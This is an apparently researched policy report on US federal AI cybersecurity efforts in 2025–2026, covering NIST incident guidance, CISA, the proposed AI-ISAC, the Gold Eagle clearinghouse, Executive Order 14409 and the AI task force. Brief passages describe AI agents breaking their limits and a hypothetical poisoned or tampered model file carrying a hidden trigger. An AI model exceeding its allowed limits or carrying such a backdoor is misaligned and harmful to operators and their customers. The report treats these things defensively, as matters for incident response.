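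Less than a year later, on 2 June 2026, Trump went beyond the existing channels by signing Executive Order 14409. The order calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The old channels may have proved inadequate, or AI may simply have become much better at hacking in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

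Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief, was leaving the agency after almost six years, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. Cerkovnik helped oversee the tracking of software flaws. The departure would not necessarily slow that work, but it came when the government was asking for more of it.

#### Incident response standards

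NIST has left the clearest record of work on the plan. It announced its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents as preparation for carrying out the plan, including updates to existing guidelines. The opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted the task the White House had given NIST and proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning or model theft. The second is harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, or a system failing in a power plant.

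A starting point for work on Trump's plan was the working definition of attacks on AI in CISA's AI playbook, published in January 2025 during Biden's last week in office. The definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. CISA had described the playbook as aligned with the roadmap and had refined it through two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI.

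At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that AI can be the victim of an incident, a tool for deception, or a way for an attacker or defender to do more with less effort. CISA's definition covers only the first of these. It is not obvious that a company needs different instructions for an ordinary break-in when the attacker used AI. Nelson also noted that NIST's general incident guidelines, last revised in 2025, do not assume that defenders use AI.

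NIST planned to start with two pieces of work, one for each category:

- **Attacks on AI.** NIST intended to update its existing advice on cybersecurity incidents. In November 2026, NIST still listed that update as future work.
- **Misuse and malfunction.** The October practices cover part of this category, since NIST, NSA and CISA deal with agents that break their limits but not with people who deliberately misuse a model.

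Johnson nevertheless calls the October document the government's most detailed guidance on the cybersecurity of the environments where developers test models. It came out almost three months after the latest date White House officials had expected. The incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer probably influenced its subject more than the plan did, since the plan discusses system failures in general terms.

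NIST also has two related drafts in progress. One is a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary version of December 2025. The other is a classification of attacks on AI systems, which now concentrates on attacks against agents. NIST (2026) released this draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. CISA had recommended an earlier edition of the classification in its roadmap, so this work has continued through both administrations. Neither the drafts nor the future work NIST announced in November includes fly-away kits.

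#### CISA's playbooks

The provision on CISA's response playbooks is the easiest to check. According to ITPro's *CISA unveils government cyber security response playbooks*, they give federal agencies standard procedures for finding, containing and recovering from incidents and for fixing vulnerabilities, with checklists that other organizations can adapt. The playbooks are separate from the January 2025 AI playbook.

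CISA does not appear to have announced an AI revision of the response playbooks in the 16 months after the plan's release. A draft could be circulating inside the government. But once the revision was finished, agencies would have to rewrite their own procedures to match it, as the White House wanted, and that would be hard to do unnoticed. The revision is therefore more likely to be unfinished than finished and unpublished.

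The changes do not look difficult. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* summarizes them as accounting for AI-specific risks and requiring security chiefs to coordinate with other officials. CISA may be waiting for NIST to update its general incident guidelines so that it has to revise the playbooks only once. It may also have put the job aside because nobody set a deadline.

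#### Military and intelligence systems

Even a new edition of the Defense Department's toolkits would be weak evidence of delivery, because the White House asked for continued refinement of work that was already under way. A useful audit would compare the editions to see whether the newer one makes AI systems harder to attack.

The intelligence standard is a more definite promise, since ODNI either issues it or does not. The White House wanted ODNI to "publish" it under an existing directive on AI, but ODNI may publish it only within the intelligence community. Companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies would probably learn of the requirements through their contracts.

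#### Frontier models

Trump went furthest beyond the plan in evaluating frontier models. Executive Order 14409 required federal agencies to design, by 1 August 2026, a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing new models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers would share certain models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott. The order also provides for classified benchmarking of models.

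The order also changed who was responsible. The plan had put CAISI in the lead. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order assigned the benchmarking and the framework to the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for Defense), acting through agencies that include NSA and CISA. Neither the roadmap nor the plan had assigned CISA a part in this work.

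### Old policy under a new name, or work for a shrinking agency

On one reading, the White House revoked Biden's AI security policy in January 2025 and restored much of it in July under another name. The provisions on guidance and vulnerability sharing support this reading best, because they match roadmap objectives 2.4 and 2.5. NIST's incident response work also supports it by using a definition that CISA wrote under Biden. The evaluation of frontier models fits if it is compared with the AI Safety Institute's work instead of CISA's.

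The plan only partly restored the earlier policy. CISA had never stopped writing guidance, so only a president's endorsement had to be restored. The parts of the policy that had stopped, such as the yearly sector assessments and the advisory board, did not resume. The White House also left out the threat to make security guidelines mandatory, which is consistent with its objection to Biden's order as a step towards regulation.

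On another reading, the White House gave new work to CISA while cutting the agency. The plan put DHS, CISA's parent department, in charge of the AI-ISAC and guidance for companies, and gave it shared responsibility for vulnerability information. CISA also owned the playbooks. The plan included no money for this work, and the administration was then asking Congress to cut more than 1,000 CISA positions. The provisions for NIST, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not support this reading, because the cuts to CISA did not affect who would do that work.

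Both readings can be true, since the first concerns the policy's content and the second the means to carry it out. The delivery record gives the second some support. Most of the visible results came from NIST or from guides that several agencies wrote together, while the playbooks, which only CISA could revise, seem not to have changed. That support is limited, because the November alert is an exception and a handful of provisions is a small sample.

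CISA's responsibilities continued to exceed its resources in 2026. In the June order, Trump told the Secretary of Homeland Security to prioritize defending civilian federal systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defending those systems is one of CISA's main jobs, but the agency was still short of staff. Yet Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when the White House presented its AI task force in the autumn.

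## The proposed AI information-sharing center

The AI-ISAC was the only new institution among the AI Action Plan's main security provisions. It does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan's release. In the meantime, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with the help of AI.

### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects reports of attacks from its members and turns them into warnings. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as hubs for the owners and operators of infrastructure in sectors such as water, finance and health care. Members often compete, and none wants customers to hear about a break-in. An ISAC lets them warn each other anonymously.

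Suppose a company that supplies hospitals downloads a free AI model to predict how many gloves and syringes its customers will order. Someone has tampered with the model file, and opening it runs hidden code that sends the company's passwords to an outside server. An ISAC for the health sector might handle the case like this:

1. The supplier's security staff notice the traffic and disconnect the machine. They send the center the file's name, its digital fingerprint (a short code that identifies an exact copy), the server's address and a description of what happened. They leave out passwords and customer records.
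2. The center's analysts examine the file and look for similar reports. They remove the supplier's name and anything that would give it away, such as the names of the hospitals it serves.
3. The center warns its members and tells them how widely they may pass the warning on. It includes the fingerprint and the address in a format that security software can read.
4. Members search their systems for the file, block the address and report what they find, which helps the center estimate how far the file has spread.
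5. The center passes the warning to other ISACs and to the government.

This works well for hidden code, because every member can search for the same file, but less well if the attacker poisoned the model's training data. The file would then contain no malicious code, but the model might badly underestimate demand for one drug whenever a particular product name appeared in an order. If a company had trained the model further on its own data, its file would have a different fingerprint but might still have the same defect. The analysts would have to work out what triggers the error and how to test for it, which takes machine learning expertise that a health-sector ISAC may not have.

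### A center for a technology

Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector. The supplier's case shows why such a center might be useful. A bank and a water utility could have downloaded the same model, but because they belong to other ISACs, they would get the warning only if the health ISAC passed it on and their own ISACs treated it as urgent.

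The lack of a sector also makes it hard to say who the members should be. The White House wrote in the plan that the center should promote sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which suggests a center for the power companies, banks and hospitals that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive describes a center for the AI industry. AI companies would exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert everyone else. A center with only one of these groups would miss much of what the other knows, because developers can see how attackers misuse their models and operators can see what a faulty model does in a real plant.

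CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a report that urges the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services. It would also give an AI center an obvious core membership of developers and data center companies. The hospital supplier would still belong to the health sector, however, so the center would still need links to other sectors.

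### JCDC.AI and its playbook

CISA already had a channel for some of this work in JCDC.AI, the AI group in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. According to CISA, the group's four-hour exercise in June 2024 brought together more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia.

CISA ran this exercise and a second one to learn what information companies and government would need to share in an AI incident but not in an ordinary one, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

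The finished playbook of 14 January 2025 explains how partners can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which legal protections apply and what CISA does with a report. CISA asked partners to add these steps to their own procedures and invited other organizations to join.

JCDC.AI resembles an ISAC, except that a government agency runs it. A company may be less willing to report a break-in to the government than to a center its own industry runs, especially if another part of the government regulates the company.

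It is unclear whether JCDC.AI still operates. In September 2025 the exercise page still listed an email address for the group, but nobody seems to have updated the page since before the change of administration. It still read that CISA "will incorporate" the lessons into a playbook, which had been out for eight months. This is weak evidence about the group itself, since a busy team can neglect its website. CISA does not appear to have announced a third exercise, a new edition of the playbook or the end of the group. The administration proposed cuts to the collaborative in two successive budget requests, so a quiet decline is more likely than growth.

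Companies can still use the playbook's advice on what to record and report, but the playbook is of limited use for sharing information unless someone at CISA reads the reports and warns others.

### From the plan to a "pre-decisional memo"

Nick Andersen gave the clearest public account of the AI-ISAC's progress shortly before he became CISA's acting director. He spoke on 3 February 2026 at a meeting of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

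According to Nextgov, Andersen told reporters that the center was "a pre-decisional memo right now", meaning that officials had a draft that had not yet been approved. He said they were considering "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline.

He said the pace was slow because officials did not want to duplicate what companies already had and were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he also wanted to avoid a design so unsatisfactory that the industry later felt it had to create "a separate, parallel group". These concerns are sensible, but they are among the first anyone would raise about such a center, and the government had not resolved them more than six months after the plan came out.

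The DHS shutdown began 11 days after Andersen spoke and probably hindered the effort. No launch seems to have been announced since. President Trump's June 2026 order creating the clearinghouse, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the center. He did not cancel the center either, so the recommendation still stands. The memo could still be moving between agencies, or officials may have dropped the idea without saying so.

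The government would also need to take care with the name when launching its planned center, because a company looking for it could easily find a separate group called "AI-ISAC" instead, or the reverse. The podcast Redefining CyberSecurity interviewed Sidney Pearl as executive director of that newly formed group before the White House made its proposal.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse has moved much faster. On 2 June 2026, Trump gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it was already running.

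The center is meant to manage a surplus of information about flaws in software, because AI models can now find them faster than people can check and repair them. According to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, officials fear attackers will use the same models against the software behind banks, hospitals and energy networks. If several companies scan the same program, they may also all report the same flaw to a volunteer who maintains the program in their spare time.

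Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software checks the reports, merges duplicates and ranks what is left. The most important reports go to the institute's coordination center, CERT/CC, which may start a coordinated disclosure with the software's maker. A White House official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said a team of government and industry engineers was working on the repairs. In July, the administrators were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them.

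Reports differ on whether the platform is new. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* calls it a new system named VINTS, the spelling The Record also uses. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says that Gold Eagle works within CISA's existing VINCE platform. The second account is probably right, because both accounts give the platform the same full name and CISA told people to continue using VINCE for traditional reports. Gold Eagle therefore seems to be a Treasury-led, AI-assisted front end for a system CISA already relied on.

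#### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Several experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) objected to the Treasury's role. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model, which helps explain the choice. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury lacked both the mission and the relationships. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships instead.

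Money is another problem. The White House (2026) said the system used "existing authorities and resources", so there was no sign of new funding. Moussouris doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts for a programme of this size, and without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. Such delays would defeat the system's purpose, because attackers can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes.

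She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws is a "juicy target" for hackers. An AI-ISAC would pose a milder version of this risk, since its files would show which companies had been attacked and how.

The experts saw most value in telling people which flaws to fix first. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are interested in, and it could help operators who cannot easily update industrial equipment reduce the risk in other ways. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, called this "a really important role for the government". His company has its own vulnerability project, Athena, and IBM, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation have launched others, so several similar projects already existed when Gold Eagle began. Andersen had worried about this kind of duplication when he discussed the AI-ISAC.

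#### Whether it replaces the AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle does part of what an AI-ISAC might have done, but it was not designed to share warnings about attacks in progress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to report active incidents through existing channels.

| Body | Who runs it | What participants share | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
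| JCDC.AI | CISA | AI security incidents and vulnerabilities | Unclear |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided; DHS to set it up | Warnings about AI security threats | Apparently not launched |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Software flaws, mainly ones found with AI | Operating since July |

The hospital supplier would probably get little help from Gold Eagle, because someone tampered with the model deliberately and no manufacturer can issue a patch for it. Other companies need to know that the file exists so they can delete it and check for stolen passwords. Gold Eagle would be more useful if the attack had exploited a flaw in the program that opens model files, since that program's maker could fix the flaw for everyone.

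Gold Eagle mostly uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software, while the AI-ISAC was meant to cover threats that involve AI itself, including vulnerabilities in models. Gold Eagle may still have taken the AI-ISAC's place politically, because it gives the administration a working body that connects AI companies with infrastructure operators, and because the same few officials at CISA and the White House cyber office would also have to build the AI-ISAC.

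### The law that protects sharing

The supplier's lawyer might well object to the report in the first step. Hospitals could sue if they learned of the break-in, and a regulator could treat the report as an admission of poor security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses most of these worries. According to Wiley Rein, the act protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, monitor their networks or deploy defences. It also protects competitors that work together on security from antitrust claims, and it limits what regulators can do with the information. The law covers sharing between companies as well as with the government, so an ISAC benefits too.

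Congress wrote the cybersecurity information-sharing law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, later extended it to 30 September 2026, and then extended it again, but only into December. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups asked Congress in November to extend the law for another ten years.

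Companies can still share information during a lapse, but without the law's protection. Short extensions are better than a lapse but a poor basis for a new center. A company that joins an ISAC has to write procedures, train staff and sign agreements, and its lawyers will hesitate if the protection may disappear in a few weeks.

Gold Eagle has the same weakness. The White House official who briefed reporters in July said the law made the clearinghouse possible and that the effort was "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Wiley Rein suggests government policies or contracts with participants might replace some of the protection. But a contract cannot easily bind anyone who never signed it, such as a hospital that wants to sue its supplier.

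Renewal would not settle every question, because Congress wrote the law before companies used AI in this way. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws voluntarily. Companies have particular reason to hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet. The law probably fits control incidents, in which an AI agent breaks its limits without any attacker, even less well, since Congress had attacks in mind. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the White House's AI task force discussed in November how to get operators to report AI-powered attacks, which will be harder if the law expires.

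### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law protects the exchange of threat data, but companies and officials also need somewhere to plan together. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave them that from 2006 until Noem abolished it in March 2025. Its main legal advantage was an exemption from the rules that require federal advisory committees to open their meetings to the public. Without the exemption, a company that describes its weaknesses to officials and competitors has to worry that the public will learn of them too.

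In February 2026, CISA was still developing ANCHOR-CI, the framework replacing CIPAC. Andersen said that month that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. He wanted working groups on specific topics, such as undersea cables or the security of industrial control systems, and a place for operators who had not fit into the old structure. According to CyberScoop, he cited industrial control as an example because its specialists had to meet under the information technology industry's council.

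AI was in the same position, since CISA's AI working group with industry also sat under that council. Topic-based groups would suit AI because its users are spread across every sector, and one such group could do some of the planning that JCDC.AI did. But a working group that meets a few times a year cannot send a warning overnight, so ANCHOR-CI would complement an AI-ISAC rather than replace it.

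CyberScoop reported that, as of February, officials had not yet decided on liability protection or on how open the meetings should be. Those two points largely determine how frankly companies will speak. In August, Stamos complained that the administration had ended an important way of working together and frozen many partnerships, which suggests that, at least in his view, the gap had not closed.

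### The states' center loses its federal money

While the administration was planning the AI center, it stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. CISA ended its agreement with the nonprofit in 2025 and offered grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

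A spokesperson for the nonprofit said the cuts would leave these governments vulnerable to attacks from foreign adversaries. The nonprofit has an interest in the money, but its members have few people to spare. In a 2024 survey of local governments, 80 percent of respondents had fewer than five employees who worked only on security. Free tools don't help much if a town's one technician has no time to install them, but the technician can act in minutes on a short warning with the address to block.

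Trump's June 2026 order continues the emphasis on tools. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security services, including access to advanced AI models where appropriate. The states' center has meanwhile found private help through a pilot with OpenAI, which the nonprofit announced in September. State and local governments and infrastructure organizations will use the company's technology to find flaws and decide which to fix first.

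The loss of funding shows the risk of designing an AI-ISAC that depends on money from DHS. A later budget cut could close the center just as its members were starting to trust it. The White House did not promise the AI-ISAC any money in the plan, so the designers would have to find another source anyway, probably membership fees. Fees tend to keep out small organizations, which need the warnings most.

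### A new center or the existing ones

The most direct case against an AI-ISAC comes from IT-ISAC, the existing center for the information technology industry. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of an attacker's many tools. Attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for either. In this view, an ISAC is useful because its analysts look at all the threats to a sector together and tell members which matter most, and splitting off the threats that involve AI would make that harder.

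The IT-ISAC also points out that the government can already share what it knows about AI threats. Trusted channels exist in both directions, the centers exchange information through a national council, and the IT-ISAC has its own forums for AI threats. A new organization would spend time and money on work that others already do.

The IT-ISAC has a stake in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and influence, but much of the evidence supports its position. CISA found in its November 2026 alert that AI toolkits made attackers faster without changing their methods. If an AI system writes a phishing email to a bank, the banking sector's own center is still the natural place to report it. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, was less sure. He told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" might prove right, or that AI might change phishing in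 a way that requires new defenses.

The comparison with phishing doesn't fit attacks on AI systems, because phishing is only a method of attack, while AI is also a product that hospitals, banks and power companies buy, often from the same few developers. A single poisoned model file can affect all of them, and few people in any one sector have the skills to understand it. AI companies also see attackers misuse their models against targets in many industries at once. A center where these companies could pool that knowledge would provide information that the sector centers can't easily produce themselves.

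The best option is probably a small specialist center that serves the existing sector ISACs. The ISACs would continue to warn their members about attackers who use AI. They would refer suspicious models and strange agent behaviour to the specialists, who would analyse them and return a warning that each ISAC could adapt. The IT-ISAC could host the team, which would address most of its objection to a new organization. Andersen's "different options" may well include something like this, but he did not describe them.

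### What a working center would need

Such a center would need AI developers and AI users as members, because a user such as a hospital supplier knows that something is wrong with a model and the developer is better placed to find out why. It would need analysts who can test models for hidden behaviour and scan files for malicious code. Its agreement with Gold Eagle would have to settle which of them handles a case that involves both an attack and a software flaw. Otherwise, companies will report to neither while they work out which to contact.

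The center would also need a long renewal of the 2015 law, preferably with a clear statement that the law's protection covers poisoned models and agents that break their limits. DHS would need Congress to provide both. DHS could start by deciding whether government or industry should lead the center, which it had not done in February. Industry leadership would probably make companies more willing to report, and CISA could contribute what it learns from intrusions into federal networks.

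Moussouris advised the Treasury to measure the situation at the outset, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The same applies to an ISAC. The number of members or reports would reveal little, since a center can collect thousands of reports that nobody reads. A better measure would be the time between the supplier's first report and a water utility in another state blocking the server. That delay would also be worth measuring now, while there is no AI center, because the IT-ISAC's argument depends on the existing centers already being fast enough.

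## Which federal bodies now lead on AI security

No single federal body leads on AI security. As of early December 2026, the Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, a center at the Commerce Department tests AI models, and a White House task force coordinates policy. The NSA director has authority to decide when a model is good enough at hacking to need special treatment. CISA still defends civilian federal networks and has a role in much of the other work, but it leads less of it than it did in 2024.

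### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department's center has had three names in three years. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the United States founded it as the AI Safety Institute during an international summit in November 2023.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, he said that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security measures, and promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure. The center became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. NIST (2025) confirmed that month that the center would stay within NIST.

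MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes its president, Brad Carson, as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was partly right, because the center continued to test models for dangerous abilities. But its current tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has more to do with trade than with safety.

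The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came into use after Trump's order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The next day, NIST updated its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Reuters was using the center's new name by 12 October.

This time the mission hardly changed. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, the first two tasks in the 2025 announcement were to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to make voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same two tasks first, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

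Official pages leave little doubt that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI are one body. The Commerce Department, in *AI Safety Institute*, describes CAISI as the reformed version of "the agency formerly known as the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The evidence that CAISI became CAISSI is less direct but still strong. NIST's CAISSI page lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, as the center's own news.

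The center's management may have changed more than its mission. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the center. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the news site The Information, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

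The center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI when the government buys it, according to a NIST news list. It is also first author on the October 2026 incident practices. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

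The center may not have enough people and equipment. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about NIST's capacity. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that the government cannot yet respond to the most extreme threats from advanced AI. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. Moving work from CISA to the Commerce Department would therefore not guarantee it more resources.

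### What the June 2026 order assigned

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a better guide to who does what than the national cyber strategy that the White House published in March. The order assigns tasks to named officials, nearly all with deadlines, while the strategy is a short statement of broad goals. The table follows the White House's published text of the order.

| Who leads | Task | Deadline |
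|---|---|---|
| DHS, through CISA | Issue directives and guidance on defending civilian federal systems, on defensive tools that use AI, and on access to such tools | 2 July |
| Department of War; Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritize the defence of military and national security systems | 2 July |
| Treasury | Form the clearinghouse, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | 2 July |
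| White House budget office | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, with the National Cyber Director and CISA | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers | 1 August |
| Attorney General | Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

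CISA has a part in four of the seven tasks, which suggests the White House had not given up on the agency. It is the sole lead on only the first task, but that task involves a "binding operational directive", which, unlike the AI guides, is compulsory for civilian federal agencies. Trump also told CISA to issue "other guidance as appropriate", so the agency again has a presidential instruction to write some guidance that involves AI, though mostly about using AI for defence. The order offers tools to private operators such as rural hospitals and community banks but places no new obligations on them.

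CISA's position is weaker on software flaws. Axios, which had a summary of the May draft order, described the clearinghouse as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning about them. The signed order kept the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, with CISA among those it consults.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult only after the May draft. That draft would also have given the government access to a new model up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30 days.

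### Who decides which models need scrutiny

The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. CISA has a say in defining that category but not the final word. The process has several steps:

1. The Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. They consult the White House and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.
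2. NSA's director determines what counts as a covered model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose which trusted partners get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

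The wording of the second step leaves unclear whether NSA's director decides only the threshold or also whether each model meets it. Under either reading, CISA's director can advise but cannot overrule NSA.

NSA is a reasonable choice for a technical judgement about hacking, since it employs people who break into foreign networks and already works with classified material. CISA's knowledge would be most useful in the fourth step, which involves deciding whether a power company or a hospital group should be among the first to test its defences against a new model. Trump left that choice to "the Federal Government" without naming an agency. CISA may not be given a role, since it did not receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos that spring.

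The word "scrutiny" also makes the process sound stricter than it is. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

NSA's director does not have to consult the Commerce Secretary in the second step, although Commerce runs the government's best-known testing center. Commerce may instead have influence through the White House, because Kratsios and Cairncross, the two officials invited to help manage CAISSI, must both be consulted. In practice, testing seems to be divided by classification. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and the bodies in the order handle the classified measurement of hacking. CAISSI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters.

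### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" task force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force and is also Trump's "AI czar", with the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is a vice chair.

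Trump wanted the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists consumers and religious organizations among the groups it would consult. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

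The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

Clayton described three subcommittees, according to EconoTimes. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, another handles incident reporting and response, and the third covers law enforcement. The first two do work similar to what CISA already does under its own statute.

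The task force met again on 12 November to discuss attacks that use AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes talks about how to encourage banking, energy and emergency services operators to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also reported progress on national standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents and share security information.

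The members discussed possible approaches but did not adopt a rule or create any new legal protection. They may not have been able to do much more. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the meeting took place as the 2015 information-sharing law neared its expiry date of 11 December.

### CISA's absence from the task force

Public accounts of the task force left out CISA from the start. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could hurt the task force's work with infrastructure operators, and their concern was reasonable. Operators in 16 sectors already know CISA as the agency that coordinates across all of them, while an intelligence director and a consumer protection regulator would have to build many of those relationships within four months. A utility may also be slower to disclose its weaknesses to an intelligence chief than to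 a civilian agency that cannot punish it.

Signs of the same problem appeared before the task force existed. In May, Axios reported that Andersen had joined early calls with technology companies about Mythos and similar models, but had little influence on what followed. One industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Suzanne Spaulding, who led CISA's predecessor at DHS, told Axios that the agency needed to help develop the plan rather than wait for "marching orders". James Lewis, a former cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role was probably the best anyone could expect.

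Axios traces CISA's decline partly to Trump himself. It cites one unnamed person familiar with his thinking, who said he associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the former director who called the 2020 election the most secure ever. If the source is right, that would explain why the White House turned to other agencies even for work that suits CISA well.

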